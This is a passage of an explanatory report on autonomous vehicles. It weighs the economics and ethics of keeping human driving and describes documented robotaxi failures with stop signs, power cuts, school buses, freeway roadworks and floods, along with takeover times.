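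The 6-cent figure is old and excludes coverage for theft and weather damage. Under the 2026 Arizona quote, the commuter pays about 20 cents a mile in total, or nearly $2,400 a year. The weekend driver pays about 59 cents a mile, most of it for the base premium. To pay for itself through insurance savings alone, a future ADS at FSD's current price would have to cut the commuter's total bill in half, including the base premium. For the weekend driver, it would have to cut the bill by more than 80 percent.

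### Relative prices and road space

People may still stop driving because the alternative has become cheaper. Templeton imagines someone being told that a trip will cost $6 if they ride and $8 if they drive. Paying a third more might seem ridiculous, even if driving costs no more than it did before. That reaction is plausible, but insurance would rarely produce such a gap. At a difference of 5 cents a mile, a trip would have to be 40 miles long for driving to cost $2 more. On a ten-mile commute the difference is 50 cents, which many people would probably pay to drive themselves.

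Charging for road space could make a bigger difference than insurance. Templeton estimates that human drivers leave an average gap of just under two seconds to the car in front, and he thinks self-driving cars could eventually manage with one second. That would almost double the capacity of a lane. A city with congestion charges could then argue for charging manual cars more because they take up more room. If the charge were $5 for a self-driving car and $10 for a manual one, someone who drove a manual car into the city 220 days a year would pay an extra $1,100. On Templeton's figures, the insurance gap for a commuter who drives 12,000 miles a year is $600.

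The case for such a charge is weaker in slow city traffic, where cars are already close together. Charging human drivers for congestion while letting empty robotaxis in for free would also be hard to justify, since Waymo's cars in California drive nearly half their miles without a passenger.

Even very high charges wouldn't end manual driving completely. Singapore makes car owners buy a certificate at auction, which Templeton says can cost as much as $100,000 for ten years, and many people still buy one. A commuter with an ordinary income would give up manual driving at a much lower price. Someone who drives into the countryside on Sundays would pay no rush-hour charge and little of the extra insurance, so these costs would mostly fall on the driving that people enjoy least.

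### Cheap robotaxis and the end of the driving licence

Robotaxis would affect people in a different order, most likely replacing seldom-used cars first, such as a family's second car. Suppose owning a car costs $6,000 a year plus 20 cents for each mile driven. A commuter who drives 12,000 miles a year pays $8,400 and would save money with robotaxis only if fares fell below 70 cents a mile. Someone who drives 2,000 miles pays $6,400 and would save at any fare below $3.20 a mile. People who keep a car for weekend drives are an exception, because they bought it to enjoy driving and a taxi ride doesn't offer that.

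Uber's president, Andrew Macdonald, expects the change to go much further. He said that in 15 or 20 years nobody would own a car or have a driving licence, because people would get around by driverless car, public transport, bicycle and scooter (Fore, 2026, *The end of the driver's license*). He called the privately owned car the most inefficient asset anyone has, since it sits idle for 98 percent of the day. Uber would profit from that future. It no longer develops its own self-driving cars but offers rides in other companies', including Waymo's, and every household that sells its car is a potential customer.

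Rush-hour demand weakens Macdonald's point about idle cars. A car that is idle for 98 percent of the day is in use for about half an hour, but many people need their cars at the same time in the morning. A robotaxi company would need enough cars for rush hour, and many of them would also stand idle at other times.

Ownership figures don't yet show a decline, and Americans still buy more cars each year than they scrap. In Census Bureau surveys from the early 2020s, about 8 percent of households had no car, slightly fewer than in 2010. Most Americans still can't use robotaxis, so these figures are weak evidence of how robotaxis affect ownership, but they show how far ownership would have to fall in 20 years.

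More than 230 million Americans have a driving licence, up from about 212 million in 2013, partly because the population has grown. But the share of teenagers with one began to fall long before robotaxis arrived. The researchers Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle found that 46 percent of American 16-year-olds had a licence in 1983 but only about 25 percent in 2014. Among people aged 20 to 24 the share fell much less, from 92 to 77 percent, which suggests that many teenagers were putting off the test rather than giving up on driving. Stricter rules for young drivers and the cost of insuring them probably contributed to the decline.

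Macdonald's prediction that nobody will have a licence is very unlikely to come true within 20 years. A person who passes the test at 18 this year will be 38 in 2046 and will only need to renew the licence to keep it, which Americans have reason to do because they also use it as identification. A steady fall in the number of new drivers is much more plausible, especially in cities where robotaxis are cheap and parking is expensive. That fall would be slow to reverse, because adults who never learned to drive would need months of practice before they could choose to drive themselves.

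## What would happen to sports cars and driving for pleasure?

Sports cars would probably outlast most other human-driven cars, because people buy them for the pleasure of driving, which a driverless car doesn't offer. A commuter may be glad to give up driving, but someone who takes a Mazda MX-5, a small two-seater, out on a Sunday morning may have no destination in mind. A ban on human driving could still force that person off the road, and the companies that build such cars could run into trouble.

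This difference also matters to the moral argument, which depends on a driverless car serving people about as well as driving does. Turner (2025), in *Choosing Less Harmful Alternatives*, calls this condition "functional equivalence". He thinks driverless cars come close to meeting it, but notes that the passenger loses the "freedom of manual control". That may be a small loss for a commuter, but the MX-5 owner makes the trip in order to drive. Turner adds that the more harm a practice does, the less exact the substitute has to be, so a sports car owner would still have to show that the danger to others was small.

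Manual gearboxes are good evidence that some buyers want to do the work themselves. A modern automatic changes gear faster than a person can, yet Porsche still offers its best-known sports car, the 911, with a manual gearbox (Smy, *Porsche rules out electric 911 sports car*). Ferrari has created a new type of manual transmission, though not a traditional one (Gallagher, 2026, *Ferrari's CEO told me why it didn't do a 'proper' manual transmission*).

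### What the makers have promised

Ferrari has taken the firmest position against self-driving cars. In June 2026 its chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, ruled out making a fully self-driving one, promised a steering wheel in every model and asked why anyone would buy a Ferrari they couldn't drive (Motor1's *Ferrari Rejects Self-Driving Cars*). The company will keep improving basic aids such as adaptive cruise control but has no plans for Level 3 automation or above, according to Sina Auto's *法拉利CEO明确拒绝L3级自动驾驶并维持多元动力路线* (2026).

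Porsche has been more flexible. Its then chief executive, Oliver Blume, told a German newspaper that "one wants to drive a Porsche by oneself" (Fortune, 2016). Two years later its North American head said the cars would always have a steering wheel and pedals, even once technology could do all the driving (The Drive's *Porsche Cars Will Always Have Steering Wheels and Pedals, Says Porsche CEO*). Another executive, Detlev von Platen, made a weaker promise, telling Fraunhofer's *You’ll be able to drive autonomously* that Porsche wanted to make the last vehicle with a steering wheel. He also thought customers would welcome a car that could park itself or creep through a traffic jam.

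Porsche has suggested a use for automation that might appeal to enthusiasts. Autocar Pro's *Porsche “will be one of the last automobiles with a steering wheel”* described a "Mark Webber function", named after the racing driver, that drives the car round a track to show the owner the best lines and braking points.

Lamborghini's recent arguments with its customers have been about engines and gearboxes instead, including one reported in Carscoops' *Collectors Want A Stick-Shift, Lamborghini's Boss Says That's Exactly The Problem* (2026). Mazda has worked since 2017 on its Co-Pilot Concept, in which a person drives while automation runs in the background, ready to stop the car if the driver falls ill. It began selling a first version in Japan in 2022.

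These promises are easy to make now, because no government requires a self-driving mode and a company that sells the pleasure of driving has good reason to praise it.

### A small market that depends on a larger one

Ferrari sold 13,640 cars in 2025. Porsche delivered 51,583 of its 911s, a record, and 18,612 of the smaller 718 models. Together these made up about one in a thousand cars sold worldwide. Manual gearboxes have also become a niche product, although nobody banned them. They went into about a third of new American cars in 1980 and go into about 1 percent now.

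The stock of older cars is much larger. Hagerty, which insures collector cars, estimated in 2021 that Americans owned about 43 million collectible vehicles. Hagerty's definition is generous, since most of those cars were built after 1980, but the estimate suggests that enthusiasts would have plenty to drive even if production stopped.

Sports car production is at risk because it shares factories, engineers and profits with more practical models. Three-quarters of the cars Porsche delivered in 2025 were SUVs, saloons and other four-door models. *Lamborghini Heard the Temerario V8 Complaints* (Feder, 2026) reports that profits from the Urus SUV are keeping Lamborghini running and that China's market for petrol supercars is collapsing. If robotaxis persuaded wealthy families to stop buying SUVs, these companies could lose much of the money that pays for new sports cars. Ferrari could probably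 raise its prices, but a maker of $30,000 roadsters would find it much harder to do so.

### Would driving survive as riding did?

People who expect driving to become a hobby often compare it to horse riding. *How will people drive in a driverless future?*, from the digital mapping company HERE, notes that cars turned travel by horse into a leisure pursuit and suggests that driverless cars could do the same to driving.

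The history of horse numbers offers some encouragement. Around 1915 Americans had about 26 million horses and mules, or one for every four people. By 1960 only about 3 million were left. The American Horse Council, an industry body, estimated that there were about 6.6 million horses in 2023, or one for every fifty people, most of them for recreation, shows or racing. The older counts cover mainly farm animals, so the comparison exaggerates the recovery since 1960, and the earlier decline was due to tractors as well as cars. Still, keeping horses as a hobby clearly replaced at least part of the old working-horse industry. If human-driven cars declined as much per person, America's 289 million vehicles would fall to about 23 million, still enough to support many garages and parts suppliers.

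The comparison with horses is weaker on road access. Horses disappeared from daily transport because cars and lorries were more useful, and riders may still use most ordinary roads, though not motorways. Drivers may not keep the same access, because a horse on a country lane is slow and mainly endangers its rider, whereas a sports car can kill people in an oncoming car. Low-slung cars also need tarmac, so their drivers couldn't move to fields and woodland trails as riders can.

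James May, a former presenter of the BBC's *Top Gear*, prefers to compare driving with canals, which no longer carry coal but are "full of people who like boats". He expects the cars that survive to be supercars and oddities, and TechRadar's *In a world of driverless cars* quotes him as saying that "the future is full of Ferraris". But pleasure boats took over canals that freight companies no longer needed, whereas hobby drivers would want to use roads still full of driverless cars.

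### What would each future cost an ordinary enthusiast?

In *Driving in the Networked Age*, Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, wants to prohibit human driving in many places but still allow it on race tracks, in large reserves and on very remote public roads.

The table estimates what four possible futures would cost someone who owns an old MX-5 and drives it 2,000 miles a year for fun.

| Future | What the owner could do | Rough extra cost per year |
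|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted road use | Drive anywhere, as now | Little, unless insurance rises |
| Dual-mode sports cars | Drive on permitted roads and let the ADS drive elsewhere | $700 to $1,200, plus the price of a newer car |
| Special licence or routes | Drive on approved roads after stricter tests | About $300 |
| Private tracks only | Drive on eight track days | About $8,000 |

The dual-mode estimate is based on either the €6,000 that BMW charged for Level 3, spread over ten years, or Tesla's $99 a month for FSD. A system good enough to drive the car everywhere could cost much more. The licence estimate assumes a $300 test every three years and $200 a year for a device that records how the owner drives. Each track day assumes $400 for entry, $250 for insurance, $250 for fuel, tyres and brakes, and $100 to hire a trailer, since the owner could no longer drive the car there. The total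 is $1,000 a day, or $10 a mile for someone who drives 100 miles.

A track-only rule would therefore be hardest on the people with the cheapest cars. Ferrari already sells some wealthy customers cars that they can drive only on a track. The MX-5 owner would need thousands of dollars a year and somewhere to keep a car that was no longer useful day to day. A track also can't replace a drive over a mountain pass or a trip to the coast with a friend.

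A special licence looks much easier to accept, and governments have made similar exceptions before. Many American states issue antique plates that restrict old cars to shows, parades and occasional drives, and London exempts most vehicles over 40 years old from its charge on polluting cars. These exceptions are easy to grant when the cars are few and rarely used. If millions of commuters claimed to be enthusiasts, a government would probably have to limit the number of licences or the miles people could drive.

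In *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, Müller and Gogoll propose a way to ban manual driving without ending it as a hobby. Their ban applies to "regular traffic", so it would still allow tracks, reserves or roads set aside for hobby drivers. They leave open whether people in automated cars should always be able to take control in an emergency.

### Cars that overrule their drivers

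Another way to keep people driving is to have the car intervene only to prevent a crash. The person steers, brakes and accelerates as usual while sensors monitor the road. Current safety aids do a little of this. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels when a car starts to slide, roughly halves the risk of a fatal single-vehicle crash. IIHS has found that automatic emergency braking cuts rear-end crashes by about half and crashes with pedestrians by about a quarter, though it found no benefit for pedestrians on unlit roads at night.

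Engineers design emergency braking to act only when a crash is very likely, because a car that brakes hard for a shadow could cause a crash itself. The system therefore often brakes too late to prevent an impact and only reduces its speed. In most cars, the driver can cancel the braking by steering or pressing the accelerator.

A stronger system would act even against the driver's wishes. *Designing a Guardian Angel* (Maurer, Erbach and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea on 24 people in a driving simulator at Bosch, the German car parts maker. As each person pulled away from a stop line, a police car crossed at high speed, and the simulated car braked and swerved to avoid it. Of the 24, 23 said they wanted such a system in their own car. The remaining participant thought he had the situation under control.

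On another drive, the researchers had people use their phones so that they would miss a turn, and the car braked hard and made the turn for them. Many disliked this, and some tried to steer or brake against it. Participants seem to have welcomed a car that saved them from a crash much more than one that corrected a harmless mistake.

Their support was also weaker than it first appeared. When the researchers asked more generally about trust in the technology, only 8 people were willing to hand over control in critical situations, 10 were undecided and 6 wanted to drive without automation. Fourteen said they would stop using such a system if it behaved erratically. All the participants came from Bosch or a nearby university and nearly all were keen on technology, so they may have been easier to persuade than the general public. The researchers didn't recruit sports car enthusiasts or test what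 happened when the car intervened by mistake.

### Would enthusiasts accept it?

Some driving enthusiasts already support technology that makes human driving safer. *This Is the Human Driving Manifesto*, in The Drive, supports "parallel automation" that prevents a driver's mistakes. *We Need An NRA-Type Lobby for Human Driving*, also in The Drive, urges enthusiasts to welcome every new safety aid, arguing that drivers who can match the safety of self-driving cars will be able to keep their licences.

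Sports car makers have also shown that electronic intervention can be part of the fun. Ferrari sells cars whose electronics let the driver slide through a corner but stop the slide from becoming a spin. Many owners accept this partly because they can turn it down or off. If a system were meant to protect strangers, drivers couldn't be allowed to turn it off on public roads, though they could be on a track.

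It would also have to limit speed before anything went wrong. Suppose a driver enters a blind bend at 90 km/h and can see only 25 metres ahead. A car braking hard on a dry road needs about 39 metres to stop from that speed. If a broken-down car is just out of sight, the driver will hit it at about 54 km/h even if the system brakes the instant it appears. To prevent that crash, the system would have to slow the car to about 70 km/h before the bend. Many enthusiasts would accept help in an emergency but resent a car that slowed them down on an apparently empty road.

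The University of Sydney's *But what if I like driving* (2018) suggests compromising by respecting drivers who don't cause accidents and using technology to control those who are a danger. This would leave good drivers alone most of the time. But a clean record is only weak evidence of safety, because even a fairly bad driver can go years without a serious crash.

### Would it answer the case for a ban?

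A car that overrules its driver avoids the problem of inattentive human supervisors that Sparrow and Howard raise, because the machine does the supervising and monitors the driver continuously. But the argument for a ban would still apply unless the car were as safe for other people as a driverless one.

That would be difficult. In the earlier example, the average human driver killed 6 third parties per billion miles and a driverless car 1.2, so the system would have to prevent 80 percent of those deaths. If it prevented only a quarter, roughly the share of pedestrian crashes that emergency braking prevents, drivers would still kill 4.5 third parties per billion miles. Some drivers might also take more risks because they trusted the car to save them. In a Munich study, taxi drivers with anti-lock brakes drove more aggressively and crashed about as often as those without.

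A careful driver would have a much better chance of matching a driverless car. If good habits and ordinary safety aids had already brought the figure down to 2, the system would need to prevent only 40 percent of the remaining deaths. The most promising arrangement for enthusiasts may therefore be a strict licence and a car that can override their driving. Such a car wouldn't be cheap, because it would need most of the sensors and software of a driverless one, and the arrangement would do little for someone with an old MX-5.

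## What does a self-driving car do when a stop sign is down or the signals are dark?

A car with a detailed map should stop where a stop sign has fallen over, because the map still shows the sign. A car that relies mainly on cameras has to work out from the junction itself that it should stop. The best-documented failures of driverless cars had other causes. In most of them, the sensors detected a flood, a school bus or a dark traffic light, but the software then did the wrong thing or left the car standing in the road. An override that only lets passengers brake wouldn't help them if the car had already stopped.

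### A fallen stop sign, step by step

Suppose a quiet side road crosses a busier one. Only the side road has stop signs, so drivers on the main road expect to go straight through. A van knocks one of the signs flat overnight, and in the morning a driverless car comes up the side road at 50 km/h.

The car's best clue is its stored map. Before Waymo opens a service, its staff drive each street to build a three-dimensional map that records features such as stop signs and crosswalks (Waymo, 2020). The software therefore has the stopping point before any camera could see the sign. *Stop sign detection and response* (Silver, Ferguson and colleagues, 2018), a Waymo patent, describes a car that decides how to respond to a mapped stop sign even if its sensors haven't detected one there. The patent doesn't prove that today's cars behave this way.

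The cameras and laser sensors may also detect the sign lying on the grass. But many stop signs aren't instructions to passing cars; a road worker might be carrying one under her arm, for example. For signs that aren't on the map, the patent therefore proposes checks such as the sign's height above the ground, its size, which way up it is and how close it is to the road or to a person. A sign flat on the verge would fail the height check, so without the map, a car built this way could recognise the fallen sign and still drive past it.

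The junction has other clues. The stump of the post may still be standing. The sign for traffic coming the other way is probably intact, and its eight-sided shape is recognisable from behind. There may be a white line across the lane, and traffic on a narrow road usually has to give way where it meets a wide one. If the car in front stops for no obvious reason, its driver may know the junction. None of these clues is certain, since paint wears off and the driver in front may not know the junction either.

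Reports from earlier cars can show later ones whether they need to stop. Waymo's cars compare what they detect with the stored map and send any difference to the operations centre and the rest of the fleet, in some cases after a check by the mapping team. This is an advantage over human drivers, who can't warn everyone else who will use the junction that day. But the company has to interpret the report correctly. If it mistook a fallen sign for one the city had removed, and deleted it from the map, every later car would lose the best evidence that it should stop.

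### Four drivers at the same junction

| Driver | Best reason to stop | Most likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Local human | Remembers the sign | Drives from habit and misses a recent change |
| Visiting human | Stop line, stump or back of the opposite sign | Drives straight through, especially at night |
| Car with a detailed map | Stored position of the sign | Follows a map that is out of date |
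| Car relying mainly on cameras | The same clues as the visitor | Detects the clues but doesn't treat them as a reason to stop |

The visiting human driver is in real danger. In 1996, three 18-year-olds in Florida died when they drove past a fallen stop sign and a lorry hit their car. In many American states, the police can't enforce a stop sign unless it is standing where drivers can see it, so the visitor may not be breaking the law by driving through. But the visitor could still be hit by a driver on the main road who doesn't know that the sign is down.

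The mapped car has a stored record of every street in the city, while the camera car relies mostly on what it sees around it as it drives, though it can look in every direction at once. Tesla's cars are the best-known example of the camera car, but they also use navigation maps, so the difference is one of degree.

A passenger who lives nearby might know that a stop sign has fallen. Suppose the robotaxi is on the main road this time, and the fallen sign is on the side road. Waymo explains that its map also shows which crossing drivers have a stop sign, and that the car can respond if one of them is approaching too fast to stop. The map doesn't show that the sign is down. A resident who had seen it that morning would want the car to slow down well before the junction, in case a driver unfamiliar with the junction came out of the side road.

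In other cases the passenger would know less. A visitor might see a junction with no sign and wonder why the car is stopping. If that passenger could order the car to keep going, it would drive through a stop that its map correctly showed. The car can't easily tell which kind of passenger it is carrying.

### When the map is out of date

The opposite error occurs when a city removes a stop sign but the map still shows it. The car then stops unnecessarily, which delays it a few seconds and may surprise the driver behind.

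A cautious designer would accept many unnecessary stops. Suppose the map shows a stop sign that the cameras don't see, and the map is wrong in nine out of ten such cases. Suppose also that an unnecessary stop wastes 10 seconds, and that missing a necessary one causes a crash once in 1,000 times. If the cars always stopped, they would make 9,000 unnecessary stops for every crash they avoided, a total delay of 25 hours. Most people would think that delay worth it to avoid a crash, although the calculation leaves out the chance that someone hits the stopping car from behind.

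An old map is more dangerous when it is wrong about the signs facing other drivers. If a city turns a four-way stop into a two-way stop, a car with the old map will still stop, but its map will wrongly show that crossing drivers must stop too. The car's safety then depends on detecting that they aren't slowing down. A passenger could help only if they knew about the change or were watching the crossing traffic.

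Map errors happen in practice. In June 2024 Waymo issued a software and mapping recall after one of its cars hit a telephone pole, as Slashdot noted. Temporary roadworks signs also confused a Waymo in Phoenix, according to heise's *Wrong-way driver*. The car drove in the wrong lane and through a red light before it stopped in a car park, where police spoke to the company's support staff.

### What the car does when it isn't sure

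The simplest response to doubt is to slow down. A car needs about 32 metres to stop comfortably from 50 km/h, but only about 8 from 25 km/h. If the software doesn't recognise the stop line until the car is 15 metres away, the slower car can still stop gently, while the faster one has to brake about as hard as in an emergency.

The car can also stop at the junction and then go when the way is clear. Most American states require human drivers to do this when traffic lights are dark. It is also a good rule for a missing stop sign, because it works whether or not the junction was meant to have one.

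If that isn't enough, the car can send a question to remote staff, who can advise it but not steer it. *Waymo Peforms Embarrassingly In Construction Cone Situation*, a post on Brad Templeton's blog 4brad, criticised this arrangement after a Waymo became stranded among traffic cones. The remote staff had given it wrong instructions and couldn't drive it out themselves. The post accepted that network delays make remote driving risky, but argued for an exception when a car is stranded.

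As a last resort, the car can stop in a minimal risk condition, preferably out of the way of traffic, but often no safe place is within reach. Stopping on a railway crossing, just past a blind bend or across the doors of a fire station makes things worse. In July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, the head of the safety regulator NHTSA, wrote to the industry about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. According to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), some had driven into active emergency scenes and others had blocked ambulances and firefighters.

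Moving to a safer place can also be dangerous. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise car hit a pedestrian and stopped, then dragged her when it tried to pull over with her underneath it.

### Have self-driving cars missed stop signs?

Most of the known cases involve stop signs that were standing and visible. In late 2025, WSJ's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* mentioned reports of Waymos rolling through stop signs. Waymo replied that its cars are designed to come to a full stop.

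In February 2022, Tesla recalled almost 54,000 cars because it had programmed a test version of Full Self-Driving to roll through four-way stops at up to 5.6 mph if the software detected nobody nearby. Tesla removed the feature with a software update. A year later it recalled about 363,000 cars, partly because the system might still enter junctions with stop signs without stopping completely.

The worst case came earlier, in 2019, when a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's simpler driver assistance system, ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at the end of a road in Key Largo, Florida. It hit a parked car and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, a young woman standing beside it. Autopilot couldn't respond to stop signs then, so stopping was entirely up to the driver. He had dropped his phone and was reaching for it with his foot on the accelerator. In 2025 a jury held Tesla one-third responsible.

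All three Tesla examples involved Level 2 systems, so the person behind the wheel was still driving and could brake. An attentive driver could have prevented the death in Key Largo. The driver had every control he needed but wasn't looking at the road, which makes the crash a warning about relying on human override.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. At its peak, 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Videos showed Waymos stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

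The cars' software could handle a dark signal. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars treat dark signals as four-way stops and crossed more than 7,000 of them that Saturday. But the software sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that it was making the safest choice. With so many signals out at once, these requests piled up, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

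A small excess of requests is enough to cause long waits. If 50 remote workers can answer 100 questions a minute between them and the cars send 150, the backlog grows by 50 every minute. After ten minutes, 500 questions are waiting, and a car that sends a new one will stand still for five minutes. It may block other cars, which then send requests too. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone had to free particular cars first. This is hard if remote staff deal with each car separately.

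Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, found the scale of the disruption concerning. Waymo paused the service and told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to its depots in waves. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small. Its fix was to send the cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions with fewer requests for help.

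A stop command would not have helped the passengers in these cars, which had already stopped. A licensed driver with a steering wheel could have moved one out of the way, if the ADS had allowed it. One rider quoted by The Drive waited several minutes, phoned customer support, then got out and walked.

### When a police officer directs traffic

During the power cut, police had to direct traffic by hand at some junctions. This is harder for driverless cars to handle than a dark signal, because an officer's gestures can override the lights, the signs and the map.

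Waymo has worked on this problem for years. Digital Trends described a video of an early prototype getting through a junction in Tempe, Arizona, where the lights were out and police were controlling traffic. But in January 2025, another video, reported by Futurism, showed a Waymo that stopped and didn't turn left while a construction worker gestured and pointed a stop sign at it.

A self-driving car that moves too soon is more dangerous than one that won't move. In November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars because they might stop for an officer's signal but not stay stopped, as 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026) explained. The recall followed a collision in which a Waymo had followed an officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes,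 Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November.

People understand that an officer hidden by a passing bus is still there and that the officer's last instruction still applies. An alert passenger who saw the car start to creep forward could have ordered it to stop, but this would have helped only if the car obeyed within a second or so.

Hogan argues in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that such cases are hard because driving is social as well as rule-based. When the lights fail, people nod and wave one another through. He asks what a robotaxi should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer. A passenger might judge that better than software, but might also be fooled.

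### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In September 2025, some Waymos began driving on too early after stopping for these buses.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, traces the fault to a conflict between two rules. One kept the car still while the bus was loading, and the other was meant to keep it out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After a software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted what other road users would do, it sometimes calculated that the waiting car was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way.

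Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. But the violations continued. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 by the time of a letter quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, including five after Waymo wrote to reassure it about the software. Education Week (2026) reported that the total had reached 23 by late January and that the district had again asked Waymo to stay off the roads while school buses were running. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the violations had happened after the fix.

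In one later case, a person made the mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children in Austin. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Nobody was hurt.

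That incident weakens the idea that a human check always adds safety. The software had correctly stopped the car, which had nobody inside to object, but a trained worker who could have kept it there sent it on.

This is the kind of failure where a stop command could have helped most, if a passenger had been aboard to give it. The car was already stationary, the flashing lights were easy to see, and the car only had to stay put. But if it responded to the command by looking for a place to park, it might drive past the bus to reach one.

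### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's trouble with roadworks shows that a fault can return after a recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records six cases of Waymos driving past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026. On 18 May, seven more Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. In some cases the software hadn't recognised the construction zone, and in others it had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

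Waymo kept its cars off freeways, updated the software in June and made more remote assistance available for cars that entered a construction zone. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June, but the problem was back by autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The next day, a Waymo tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing all the traffic behind them, and drove briefly onto the shoulder.

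California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway trips across the country and issued another recall. At the end of November, it was still working on a permanent fix. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, so its crash rates don't include them.

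Passengers could sometimes have anticipated these mistakes. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* linked to a report about a Bay Area couple who said a Waymo had sped through a construction zone with police following. A stop command would work best before the freeway ramp, while the car could still pull over on an ordinary street. Inside the construction zone, stopping could leave the car in the path of a construction vehicle, or beside fast traffic with nowhere safe for the passengers to get out. A passenger who took over the steering could perhaps leave the closed lane, but would have to rejoin fast traffic at low speed.

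### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its sensors detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed and drove in. The Next Web (2026) reported that nobody was hurt.

Waymo recalled 3,791 cars. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows that the first remedy used weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when the cars could drive. The remedy didn't make the software stop for deep water, and Waymo was still working on a permanent fix.

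That approach failed in Atlanta a month later, when a sudden storm flooded streets before the National Weather Service had issued a flash flood advisory, one of the signals Waymo uses to decide when to restrict its cars. An empty Waymo drove into a flooded road and got stuck, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026), and the company suspended its service in the city. Its San Antonio service had been on hold since late April.

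Another Waymo in the same storm did have a passenger, Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the Atlanta newspaper AJC. Her 20-minute commute took two and a half hours, and the car got stuck three times (AJC, 2026). First, it tried to pull over for safety and entered a flooded church car park, and a customer service agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, stopped for five to ten minutes, then got out by itself. The third time, on a flooded road under a bridge, Knudsen could see cars moving more easily in the left lane, but the Waymo took the right lane, where the water was deeper, and an agent had to reverse it again.

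This is the best documented case for giving an alert passenger some control. With a steering wheel, Knudsen could have chosen the left lane or turned round. A stop command might have kept the car out of the second flood if she had noticed the water soon enough. But it could also have led the car to repeat its first mistake, when it entered the car park while trying to find a safe place to stop. A passenger who orders a stop still relies on the ADS to choose where, and the ADS may choose badly in a flood.

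Human drivers misjudge floods too. The storm left several vehicles under water on the Downtown Connector, Atlanta's main freeway, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*. Knudsen saw other cars get through the left lane, but someone alone on a dark road would have had to guess the depth of the water, and might have guessed worse than the car.

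Waymo still hadn't solved the problem by the end of the year. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that the company paused its service there on 18 November after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Pausing the service is a form of human override, and it can protect cars that have nobody in them. But the company has to act before the water rises, and a pause doesn't help a passenger whose car is already driving into the water.

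## Can an occupant take over in time, and what if they are asleep?

Someone who is already watching the road can often take over a self-driving car within two or three seconds. A person absorbed in a game may need seven or eight, plus several more to understand the traffic around them, and a person who has just woken up may drive badly for minutes. Taking over could have helped the passenger in the Atlanta floods, who was awake and had time to look at the water, but nobody can count on a takeover in a sudden emergency.

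### The steps of a takeover

Suppose a self-driving car on a motorway is approaching a mattress in its lane. The person in the driver's seat first has to notice the problem, either by hearing the car's alarm or by seeing the mattress. Then they have to understand the situation, including how far away the mattress is and whether another vehicle is alongside. They have to decide whether to brake or change lanes, get their hands and feet to the controls, and act. After that they have to stabilise the car, because a driver who swerves too sharply can miss the mattress and hit the barrier.

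Researchers usually measure takeover time from the alarm to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking, so it doesn't include the time the driver then needs to stabilise the car. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026), a paper on warnings that combine smells with sounds, points out that a driver can respond quickly and still carry out the manoeuvre badly.

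Most experiments also include an alarm, which makes the task easier. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that alerts cut takeover time by 64.7 percent, though other researchers have found a smaller effect. In an edge case, the ADS may not recognise the problem, so there may be no alarm. The occupant then has to notice the danger unaided, and will usually take longer to respond than the published takeover times suggest.

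### How long do people take?

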